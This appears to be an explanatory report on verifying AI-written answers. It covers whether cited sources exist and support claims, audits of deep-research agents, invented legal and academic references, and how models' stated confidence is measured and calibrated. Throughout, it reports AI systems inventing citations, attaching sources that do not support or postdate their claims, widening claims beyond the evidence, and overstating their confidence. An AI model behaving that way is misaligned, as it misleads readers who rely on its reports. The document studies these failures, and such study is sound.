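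The passage may not be about the claim. In the test without the fact-checkers' evidence, the Tribunal checked the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One passage, written for an unrelated news story, attributed a statement to a prank website called React 365. The auditor treated that website as the source of the vegan claim, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". The quotation was genuine, so the program that checked quotations did not reject it. An unrelated passage can also lead to a wrong "supported" verdict.

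A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasoning. In an earlier experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the Tribunal corrected three of the single judge's errors, but the researchers read the three explanations and found that two were unsound. For an important claim, a person should read the passage as well as the label.

Finally, the checker may have found evidence in a source that isn't mentioned in the answer. For example, Harrow Mills's accounts can support a claim about its revenue even though the news story the chatbot linked to contains no revenue figures.

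## Whether a cited source supports the statement

Readers use the links in an AI-written answer to check it, so it isn't enough for a cited source to exist. If the sentence about Harrow Mills' revenue ends with a link to a newspaper story, that citation can fail four tests.

| Test | How the reference could fail | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | No newspaper ever published the story. | Look it up in a database or archive. |
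| Access | The story exists, but the link is dead or leads to a paywall. | Open the link. |
| Support | The story is about the company's new mill and gives no revenue figures. | Read it against the sentence. |
| Quality | The story gives 12%, but the company has since corrected its accounts. | Find out where the figure came from and whether it is current. |

A program can check in seconds whether a cited source exists and can be accessed. Checking whether it supports the statement requires reading it, and judging its quality takes some knowledge of the subject. A claim can be true even if its reference fails these checks, because a chatbot can attach a bad link to a correct figure.

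### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since collected similar cases from dozens of countries. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his collection had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

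The quarterly count in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. A little over halfway through the fourth quarter, Charlotin had logged 117 cases. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, though the recent figures may still grow as courts rule on older filings. With few exceptions, the database includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses invented material that nobody noticed.

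Hicks describes a free tool called Citation Lookup, which shows whether a cited case exists. A version for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on record. Neither version checks whether the case supports the lawyer's point, so someone still has to read the case. Later courts may also have overturned it, which lawyers check with another tool called a citator.

Correcting a citation without rereading the case can leave the main error in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a brief in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* that contained invented quotations attributed to real decisions. The lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided.

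Models can still hallucinate when they have access to real cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools with retrieval. *Handling Hallucinations* also mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", which covers whether a source supports the statement as well as whether it exists.

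### Invented academic references

Invented references are still becoming more common in research papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes a *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues that found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) used a different method and found much larger numbers. It measured the rise in references that match no known publication and treated that rise as invented references. By August 2025, their estimated share ranged from 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, a server used mostly by social scientists. The paper estimated 146,932 invented references across four collections for all of 2025. For PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, it estimated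 8,140 in August alone, twice the total in the *Lancet* study. Both methods show a steep rise, but the true number is uncertain because a count of individual fabrications misses some, and a rise in unmatched references can include real publications that the matching failed to find.

Checks for invented references can easily produce more false alarms than correct detections. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of survey papers on language models were phantoms. The researchers then reread the reference lists of 50 surveys from their source files and found a rate of about 0.14%. Nearly all of the original 17% came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, a screening step left 464 suspicious references, and people confirmed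 only 30 as invented. When a lookup fails, someone should therefore search for the reference manually before accusing anyone of inventing it.

Some invented references include real details. One in *Testing Our Foundations* had the title and conference of an existing paper, but none of the listed authors had written it. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with wrong details. This difference matters because a real paper cited with the wrong year can still support the statement. A lookup should compare the title, authors and year together, since one may match when the others are wrong.

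A link is weak evidence that a reference is real. Among references that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in 2023, 18% of the invented ones included a link, compared with 5% of the real ones, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Looking up a reference is more reliable than asking a model whether it exists. The 13 models tested in *GhostCite* (2026) were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

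### How DeepTRACE measures citations

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sources support the statements made by chatbots that search the web and by deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. The method splits an answer into statements and marks which ones are relevant to the question. A program then downloads the full text of every source the answer lists, and two tables record how the statements and sources relate.

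The *citation matrix*, C, and the *factual support matrix*, S, each have a row for each statement and a column for each source. A cell in C is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it doesn't. A cell in S is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. A program can fill in C from the links, but a judge model (here, GPT-5) has to compare every statement with every source to fill in S.

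Three of the method's eight measures concern support:

citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) ÷ ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) ÷ ΣS

unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ all relevant statements

The multiplication is cell by cell, so C × S is 1 only where the answer cites a source that supports the statement. Σ means the sum over all cells. Accuracy is therefore the share of the answer's citations that are correct, and thoroughness is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes.

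The paper's example is an answer with seven statements, six of them relevant, and five sources. The first six statements contain all the citations.

| Statement | Cited source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Supports the statement |
| 2 | 2 | Supports the statement |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | Neither supports it, and nor does any other listed source |
| 4 | 2 | Supports the statement |
| 5 | 5 | Supports the statement |
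| 6 | 4 | Doesn't support it, but another listed source does |

Four of the seven citations are correct, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support matrix contains ten 1s, because some statements have several supporting sources. For example, source 4 also supports statement 1, which doesn't cite it. Citation thoroughness is therefore 4/10, or 40%. Only statement 3 has no supporting source in the list, so the share of unsupported statements is 1/6, or 17%.

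One measure isn't enough. Statement 6 counts as supported, but a reader who clicks its link won't find the evidence. A low thoroughness score can also be misleading. If three sources support each statement and the answer correctly cites one of them every time, its thoroughness is only 33%, although the reader can check every statement.

### What DeepTRACE found

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems and collected 2,727 answers. There were 168 questions about debated issues, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results date from August 27, 2025, and newer products have since replaced many of these systems. The table covers the five deep research agents and GPT-5's ordinary web search.

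| System | Sources listed | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
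| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |

The other three systems, ordinary search chatbots, had citation accuracies between 40% and 68%. The paper's abstract gives an overall range of 40% to 80%, but GPT-5 web search fell below that range.

Listing more sources didn't reliably improve support for the statements. YouChat listed 57 sources on average but left two thirds of them uncited, and three quarters of its relevant statements had no support. GPT-5 did far better as a deep research agent than in ordinary search, so knowing which model a product uses tells you little about how well the product cites its sources.

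### How reliable the DeepTRACE figures are

The judge model made roughly 80,000 support decisions. To test it, two people labeled 100 statement–source pairs, and their labels had a correlation of 0.62 with the judge's. If supported and unsupported pairs are equally common and the judge errs equally often in both directions, the correlation equals 2 × agreement − 1, so 0.62 would mean 81% agreement, with about one decision in five wrong.

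Errors on that scale would make the systems look more alike than they are. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.81, the Rogan–Gladen correction raises GPT-5 deep research's citation accuracy from 79% to 97% and lowers GPT-5 web search's from 31% to 20%. These corrected figures are illustrative, because the judge's errors may not be symmetrical or equally common for every system. They suggest that the large gaps in the table are real, but a difference like that between 58% and 62% could easily result from the judge's errors.

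The program couldn't read about 15% of the linked pages because they were missing or behind a paywall. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left these sources out of the calculations that needed the full text. If 15% of GPT-5 deep research's citations led to such pages, its accuracy over all citations would be between 67% (if none of those pages supported their statements) and 82% (if all of them did). Leaving out unreadable pages can also make a statement look unsupported when its only supporting source is behind a paywall.

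Some of the table's figures are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's averages imply about six citations per answer, three or four of them correct, but only about one supported relevant statement for every six answers. Both can be true only if nearly all the correct citations belonged to statements that the judge had marked as irrelevant. The 97.5% figure is therefore poor evidence that Perplexity's answers had almost no support.

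Like the entailment model described earlier, DeepTRACE can't combine evidence. It compares each statement with one source at a time, so if a statement needs figures from two reports, DeepTRACE counts both citations as wrong. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) adds a third label, partial support, which reduces this problem but doesn't show whether two partially supporting sources are enough together. In its test of four deep research systems, the cited source fully supported the claim in 55% to 71% of cases.

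### Judging the citation separately from the claim

A bad citation and a false claim need different corrections. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately in reports collected in July 2025. It compared cited statements with the pages they cited, and had two web-connected models vote on whether uncited statements were true. For OpenAI Deep Research, the cited page matched the statement 79% of the time, and the voting models judged 96% of the uncited statements correct. For OpenAI's o3 model with search tools, the figures were 31% and 82%. These results suggest that many statements with bad citations may be true, but they don't show that uncited statements are more reliable than cited ones, because the two checks used different statements and methods.

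Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, apply both checks to the same statement. They evaluated 360 reports from nine deep research systems, including ones using GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. When a score depends on a doubtful fact, the judge model quotes the exact passage and asks one narrow question about it. The system opens the links in that passage before searching for anything else, and the judge returns two verdicts:

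- The *citation* verdict can use only the pages that the report itself linked to.
- The *fact* verdict can also use pages that the checker found.

Better evidence from a further search can change the verdict on the fact but not the verdict on the citation. A cited page that won't open counts as insufficient material, not as a contradiction.

Whether a source supports a statement and whether the statement is true need separate verdicts, because the two problems need different corrections. Suppose a model writes that Harrow Mills' revenue rose 12% and links to a news story. If the story doesn't give the company's revenue but the accounts confirm the rise, the link needs replacing and the sentence can stay. If the story gives 12% but the accounts show 2%, the story supports the sentence, but the sentence needs correcting.

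In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a Gemini report on removing alcohol from wine described a machine called a spinning cone column. The report gave specific temperatures and cited a study, but the study was about another process, GoLo, which has no moving parts and runs under different conditions. The source existed and was on the right general subject, so a checker had to read it to find the error. The report's score for evidence on that criterion fell from 4 to 3 out of 5.

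Evidence was also where the judge agreed least with people. A reviewer compared 80 pairs of reports, and the system matched the reviewer's preference on evidence in 59% of them, compared with 86% (69 of 80) for overall quality. Separate verdicts make an error easier to locate, but adding the verification results didn't make the judge more accurate overall, and it still matched the reviewer on 69 pairs. The checks also made mistakes, including mismatched publication years and lower scores for sources that the system couldn't open.

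### Planted miscitations and widened claims

Natural errors are a poor test of a checker because nobody knows how many it missed. In *Scientist Crew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) used planted errors instead. Their system, ScientistCrew, uses 30 AI agents to write a research paper from a study's code and results. One agent, the citation auditor, compares each sentence that cites a paper with that paper's abstract and labels the sentence supported, unsupported or unverifiable. Another, the claim auditor, compares the new paper's claims with a list of what the study's data support.

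Nguyen and Bagci changed five citations in a finished paper to point to real papers that didn't support the sentences. For example, a sentence about robust loss functions now cited a paper on loss correction. They also rewrote six claims to go beyond the study's evidence. A result that held for one dataset became a result for both, and a statement that the method hadn't been compared with other noise-robust methods became a claim that it outperformed them. They changed no numbers, so a program that only recalculates figures couldn't have found the errors.

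In each of three runs, both auditors flagged every planted error. The citation auditor raised no false alarms on six untouched citations. The claim auditor raised two in total on 19 untouched claims, both about explanations that the paper supported with arguments but not measurements.

This is encouraging, but the test used only one paper and eleven errors, and repeating it three times didn't add new ones. An auditor that catches 70% of miscitations would still catch all five about one time in six, since 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. The citation auditor also reads only abstracts, so if the supporting sentence is in the body of the cited paper, its best possible answer is "unverifiable".

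Results for widened claims were worse in a manual audit, in which two people checked five finished papers (two by ScientistCrew and three by a single AI agent). Among 82 sentences with citations, they found one that its source only partly supported. Five other sentences claimed more than the studies had tested. One said label noise lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. The claim auditor had linked a similar sentence to a supported claim about logistic regression and then accepted the wider wording.

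Nguyen and Bagci responded by making the system also list what each study had not tested, and the auditor then caught four of the five sentences, up from three. They wrote the new rules after seeing these errors, so the improvement may not carry over to other papers. Any citation can involve the same mistake. A source about one English mill can't support a sentence about British mills in general, even if every number matches.

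### References added after the answer

A system can search first and write from what it finds, or write first and look for references afterwards. The finished answers may look identical. Suppose a model writes from memory that Harrow Mills' revenue rose 12%, then searches for that sentence and links to the closest match. Because the query is the claim itself, the search is unlikely to return evidence against it.

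A reference added this way can still support the claim. If it leads to accounts with both years' revenue, the reader can check the claim just as well as if the model had read the accounts beforehand. But the link doesn't show where the model got the figure, so it would be wrong to describe the answer as based on that source. If the closest match only mentions the company, the reference passes the existence and access tests but fails the support test.

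DeepTRACE can detect that a cited page doesn't support a sentence, but it can't show when the system found the page, because it examines only the finished answer. That would require a log of which pages the system opened and when it wrote each sentence.

In ScientistCrew, a program first fetches abstracts, agents then take notes with exact quotations, and the writing agents may cite only the fetched papers. This prevents invented references, but a writing agent can still cite a real paper for a statement it doesn't support, so the citation auditor is needed to catch this.

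A person or program checking an answer may also add references. If the checker replaces a bad link with a good one and then scores the corrected version, the score measures the checker's search rather than the original answer. The checker should therefore still record the original link as failed and label the new reference as the checker's addition.

### Whether the source is good enough

A source can support a sentence word for word and still be a poor basis for it. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on court decisions that had been set aside. These decisions are real and support the point they are cited for, but they are no longer valid precedent.

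A source can also be unsuitable because it falls outside the user's request. In another of Wu and colleagues' cases, the user had asked for research from before May 2024, and the report cited a study of 413 caregivers dated only "2024". The journal had published the study on September 27, so it fell outside the requested period, whatever its findings. Checking the date is simple but requires the full publication date, which many reference lists omit.

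A source's quality also depends on the claim it is cited for. Harrow Mills' own website is a good source for what the company announced but a weak one for whether its flour is the best on the market. *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026), from the critical blog The AI Downside, describes an extreme case. It says the firm Trellner Research found three linked websites with 215,128 machine-made pages recommending the "best software", and that together these sites had become the third-largest source of evidence behind Perplexity's product recommendations.

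The blog also reports a Haus Research audit of 1,826 citations about technology companies. In 34.7% of cases, the page either wouldn't open or contained none of the cited figures. Because this percentage combines both problems, we can't tell from it how many links were broken and how many led to the wrong page, which is a good reason to record the four tests separately.

### Several pages repeating one source

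An answer could cite dozens of pages from the three linked websites that all agree, but their agreement doesn't confirm the claim because the pages have the same owner. Agreement between news sites that copy each other's figures doesn't confirm those figures either.

Suppose an answer cites three newspapers for Harrow Mills' revenue. If each newspaper read the accounts independently and had a 10% chance of getting the figure wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If two of them copied the first, the chance is 10%, because only one newspaper read the accounts.

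DeepTRACE's source necessity measure is the share of listed sources needed to support all the supported statements. In the seven-statement example, it is 3/5. A low figure means that many sources support the same statements, but the measure can't distinguish independent confirmation, such as two researchers measuring the same thing separately, from two copies of a press release.

To tell independent sources from copies, the checker has to trace each page back to its origin. Identical wording, the same unusual rounding or the same mistake suggests copying, and many articles name the report or news agency they relied on. The checker should then count origins instead of pages. If Harrow Mills issues a press release saying its revenue rose 12% and three news sites rewrite it, all four pages have one origin, the company. They are good evidence of what the company announced, but the three rewrites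 add no evidence that revenue actually rose 12%.

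## What stated confidence is and how it is measured

If a chatbot writes "I'm 90% sure that Harrow Mills' revenue rose 12%", it produced both numbers the same way, as plausible continuations of the text. A checker can compare the 12% with the company's accounts, but no document can show whether 90% was the right level of confidence for a single claim. To judge that, the checker needs a record of many claims made at 90%.

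### Numbers, hedges and tone

Stated confidence can be a number, a hedge or a tone. Numbers are the easiest to score, but models don't always supply one in a usable form. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked small models for their confidence after each answer. With one version of the prompt, their program could extract a number from fewer than 5% of Mistral 7B's replies on three of the five tests. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, needed a backup rule to find the probability in 331 of 19,604 replies, mostly because one model often put it in bold and another sometimes left out the label. An evaluation should therefore report how many replies lack a usable number.

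A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a statement, such as "probably" or "I think". To convert hedges into numbers, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled 115 expressions of certainty and uncertainty from psychology research, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. They average the values if an answer contains several of these expressions.

A sentence can sound certain as a whole even if it contains no word about certainty, as "Revenue rose 12%" does. Researchers usually have a judge model rate this tone. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the judge score each statement from 0 (not at all assertive) to 1 (extremely assertive), and checks this method against human ratings. The judge is instructed to give the maximum score to an answer that avoids the question, so refusals need to be counted separately.

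### How to estimate internal confidence

Researchers estimate internal confidence in several ways.

**Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose "12%" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Their product is 0.36, but products shrink as answers get longer, so Kim and Kang use the geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This measures how likely the model is to write that exact text. If the model is equally likely to write "twelve percent", the probability is divided between the two versions, even if the model would give the same figure every time.

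**P(True).** The evaluator shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "true". This avoids the problem of alternative wordings. The name is also used for a different method. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had no access to token probabilities, so they had the model write the probability in a second call, which makes their P(True) another stated number.

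To measure **agreement**, the evaluator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts how often the answers match. If seven of ten answers give 12%, agreement is 70%. This works with any chatbot but requires extra calls.

**Activations** are the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. Researchers can look for patterns in them that accompany right and wrong answers, but only if they can run the model themselves.

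### Calibration error, the Brier score and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and six are right in each group.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.24 |
| All answers | 12 of 20 | 0.15 | 0.285 |

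*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = (10 ÷ 20) × |0.6 − 0.9| + (10 ÷ 20) × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15

Confidence scores take many values, so researchers usually group answers into ten confidence bands, such as 80–90%, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each band.

The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The 10 answers given at 90% confidence, 6 right and 4 wrong, therefore average (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33. The score for all 20 answers is 0.285, which is worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% every time would have scored.

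*Discrimination* is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Here AUROC is exactly 0.5, because an answer given at 90% is no more likely to be right than one given at 60%.

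Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. If the model had given all 20 answers 60% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to check. If it had given 40% to every right answer and 30% to every wrong one, AUROC would be 1 and the calibration error 0.48. People need discrimination to decide which claims to check first. They also need calibration if they use the confidence as a probability, for instance to estimate an expected loss.

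Calibration error can also be low because overconfidence on some questions cancels out underconfidence on others. A model that gives 80% confidence for every answer, and is right on 60% of finance questions and 100% of geography questions, has a calibration error of zero if there are equally many of each.

All three measures depend on correct marking, because a confident right answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions and read every answer their program had marked wrong. Some were right, such as "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell". After they corrected the marks and dropped one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet.

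### Results from recent large models

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst, 0.367. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. Two models beat the human tester.

Some strong models barely vary their stated confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. It was close to calibrated in the standard version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

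Stated confidence can still help rank very hard problems by how likely a model is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13 after an audit and had it attempt the other 87. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that when a conjecture it settled was paired with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher predicted probability about 71% of the time.

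On an unusual task, ranking answers by confidence can be useless or can put wrong answers above right ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell a writer's age from the text. For five of them, confidence was unrelated to correctness or was higher on wrong answers. Sending only the low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would miss many errors. A good result on trivia therefore doesn't justify relying on the same model's confidence about company accounts.

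### Probabilities that don't add up

If exactly one of four options is correct, the probabilities of the four should total 100%. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether this holds for the confidence of six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They presented each option of a multiple-choice question as the answer and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers from 0 to 1.

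The average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the option appeared as the model's own answer, and from 135% to 243% when it appeared as the user's suggestion. The word scale inflates the totals somewhat, since four answers of "medium" already add up to 200%, but the totals exceeded 100% with all three methods.

The probabilities a system gives to competing answers can also add up to less than 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked separately about three labels, only one of which could apply. The probabilities from a system called Jev added up to 1.14 on average, while Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities added up to 0.71. Dividing each probability by the total makes them add up to 1, but the results still differed by about 0.09 from the probabilities the same systems gave when choosing among all three labels at once.

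*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures the inconsistency by the profit it would guarantee someone betting against the model. Suppose a model gives a 55% chance that a share price will rise and a 50% chance that it won't. Someone could sell it two bets, one on each outcome and each paying $1 if it wins, for $1.05 in total. They would pay out $1 whatever happened and keep five cents. For GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts on 100 combinations of stock and day, the guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2% of the stakes and reached 1% in six cases. These amounts are small but larger than rounding could produce.

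### Higher confidence in a model's own answers

The lower totals for the user's suggestions come from what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias. The two versions differed only in where the same answer appeared in the conversation. On average, confidence in the model's "own" answer was 16 points higher with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with the word scale. This might be surprising, because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

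The effect varied widely. With percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, the three methods gave increases of 8, 11 and 22 points.

In the multiple-choice test, the researchers inserted every option as the model's answer, including ones it would never have chosen. The same bias appeared on questions without listed options but was smaller, averaging 8 to 20 points.

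Their remedy is to put the answer in a user message before asking the model about it. This reduced calibration error in nearly every test. But the bias affected right and wrong answers alike, so removing it mainly lowers the stated confidence and may not make it more useful for finding errors.

### When only the wording changes

A model's confidence in a fact shouldn't depend on how the fact is written. Kim and Kang gave five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two accepted forms of the same correct trivia answer. Stated confidence was 11 points higher on average for the standard form than for the first alternative on the list. Correct answers received only 6 points more on average than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs the correct answer received less.

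How a model is asked for its confidence also matters, even with newer and larger models. Meyer and colleagues kept DeepSeek Flash's and Sonnet 5's answers fixed and asked about confidence in two other ways, including asking for the probability that the answer was *wrong*. The scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average. If a system sent every answer with confidence below 80% to a person, the change of wording alone would change whether 4% to 9% of answers were sent.

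Token probabilities are no more stable. Kim and Kang measured the probability of the same answer after different prompts. It averaged 0.15 after the question alone and 0.73 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked for a confidence score. The AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the prompt changed how the answers ranked as well as their scores. A threshold chosen with one prompt may therefore fail with another.

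### The gap between stated and internal confidence

This instability makes it hard to say whether stated or token-based confidence is better. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, which was higher than that of token probability measured after the bare question but lower than that of token probability measured after the original prompt. A comparison that doesn't give the full prompt is therefore hard to interpret. The effect of the prompt also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

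The largest gaps come from small models on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee gave five models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters questions with ten options each, and the models answered 16% to 29% correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token-based confidence. For Llama 3.2 3B, the calibration error was 0.085 with token probabilities and 0.625 with stated numbers. On four easier tests, the error with stated numbers was usually close to or lower than the error with token probabilities.

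Token probabilities can be overconfident too, especially after a model has been trained to follow instructions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the six models with their pretrained versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the later training and chat format raised accuracy from 63% to 69%, but calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.17. Across the six models, calibration error rose by an average of 0.16.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated stated confidence to a small group of components in two 3-billion-parameter models. They replaced a wrong answer in the conversation with the right one and recorded which components changed the model's tendency to state high confidence. Adjusting ten of these components cut Llama 3.2 3B's calibration error on one test from 0.57 to 0.02, with a Brier score of 0.16. But a model that was right 20% of the time and stated 20%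 confidence in every answer would do about as well on both measures, so these figures don't show that the adjusted model stated higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

Hedges and tone are also poor guides to internal confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a measure that compares how decisively a model words each assertion with how consistently it repeats that assertion. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to internal confidence. Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7. One reason may be that a hedge has no fixed meaning for a model. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the same expression went with quite different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions.

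### What "very likely" means to people and models

When asked directly, models interpret probability words much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to convert 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100 and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree widely with each other about that word.

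The models tended to give probability words higher numbers than people did, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "certain". If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its reader has in mind, the reader will underestimate the risk.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked what number that word represented. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by an average of 4.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. GPT-5.4 nano and three small open models were off by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than the average error of 25 they would get by answering 50 every time.

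Duan and colleagues took GPT-4o's answers to science questions and chose the value for each expression that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right. The value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and the value for "almost certain" was 0.677, compared with 0.920. These values seem to contradict the previous results, but Duan and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4o what the words meant.

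The 0.355 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o uses "very likely" to mean a 35.5% chance, and it may not be the share of "very likely" answers that were right. The published values run from exactly 0 for "likely" to exactly 1 for "absolutely certain", which suggests they were rescaled. They also come from one older model and one set of questions.

The two studies measure different abilities. A model can correctly predict that people read "very likely" as about 85% and still use the phrase for claims that are right much less often. A checker can use human ratings to estimate how a reader will interpret "very likely", but needs the model's track record to know how often such claims are true.

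### Agreement among repeated answers

For long answers, agreement can be measured claim by claim. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had five models write biographies and descriptions of scientific and geographical subjects. They split each text into claims and generated ten more texts from the same prompt. An entailment model then estimated the probability that each new text entailed the claim:

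agreement score = average entailment probability over the ten texts

If the original text gives 1887 as the year Harrow Mills opened and the other texts give various years, the score is low. Generating more than five extra texts brought almost no further benefit.

The best scoring method in each test had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, and this simple average was always the best or within 0.01 of it. Stated confidence did worse. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, that removes about 23 false ones and 27 true ones, and leaves about five false ones. The scores are also poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being true. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

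Meyer and colleagues found the opposite ranking with DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement among repeated answers. However, their study used short trivia answers, three repetitions and simple text matching, and the two models made only 17 errors in total. The two studies therefore don't settle which method is better in general.

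Agreement between repeated answers fails as a sign of accuracy when the model has learned something false. The answers aren't independent evidence because they all come from the same model. If its training strongly favors one wrong answer, it will keep giving that answer. In Meyer and colleagues' test, all three repetitions confirmed four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

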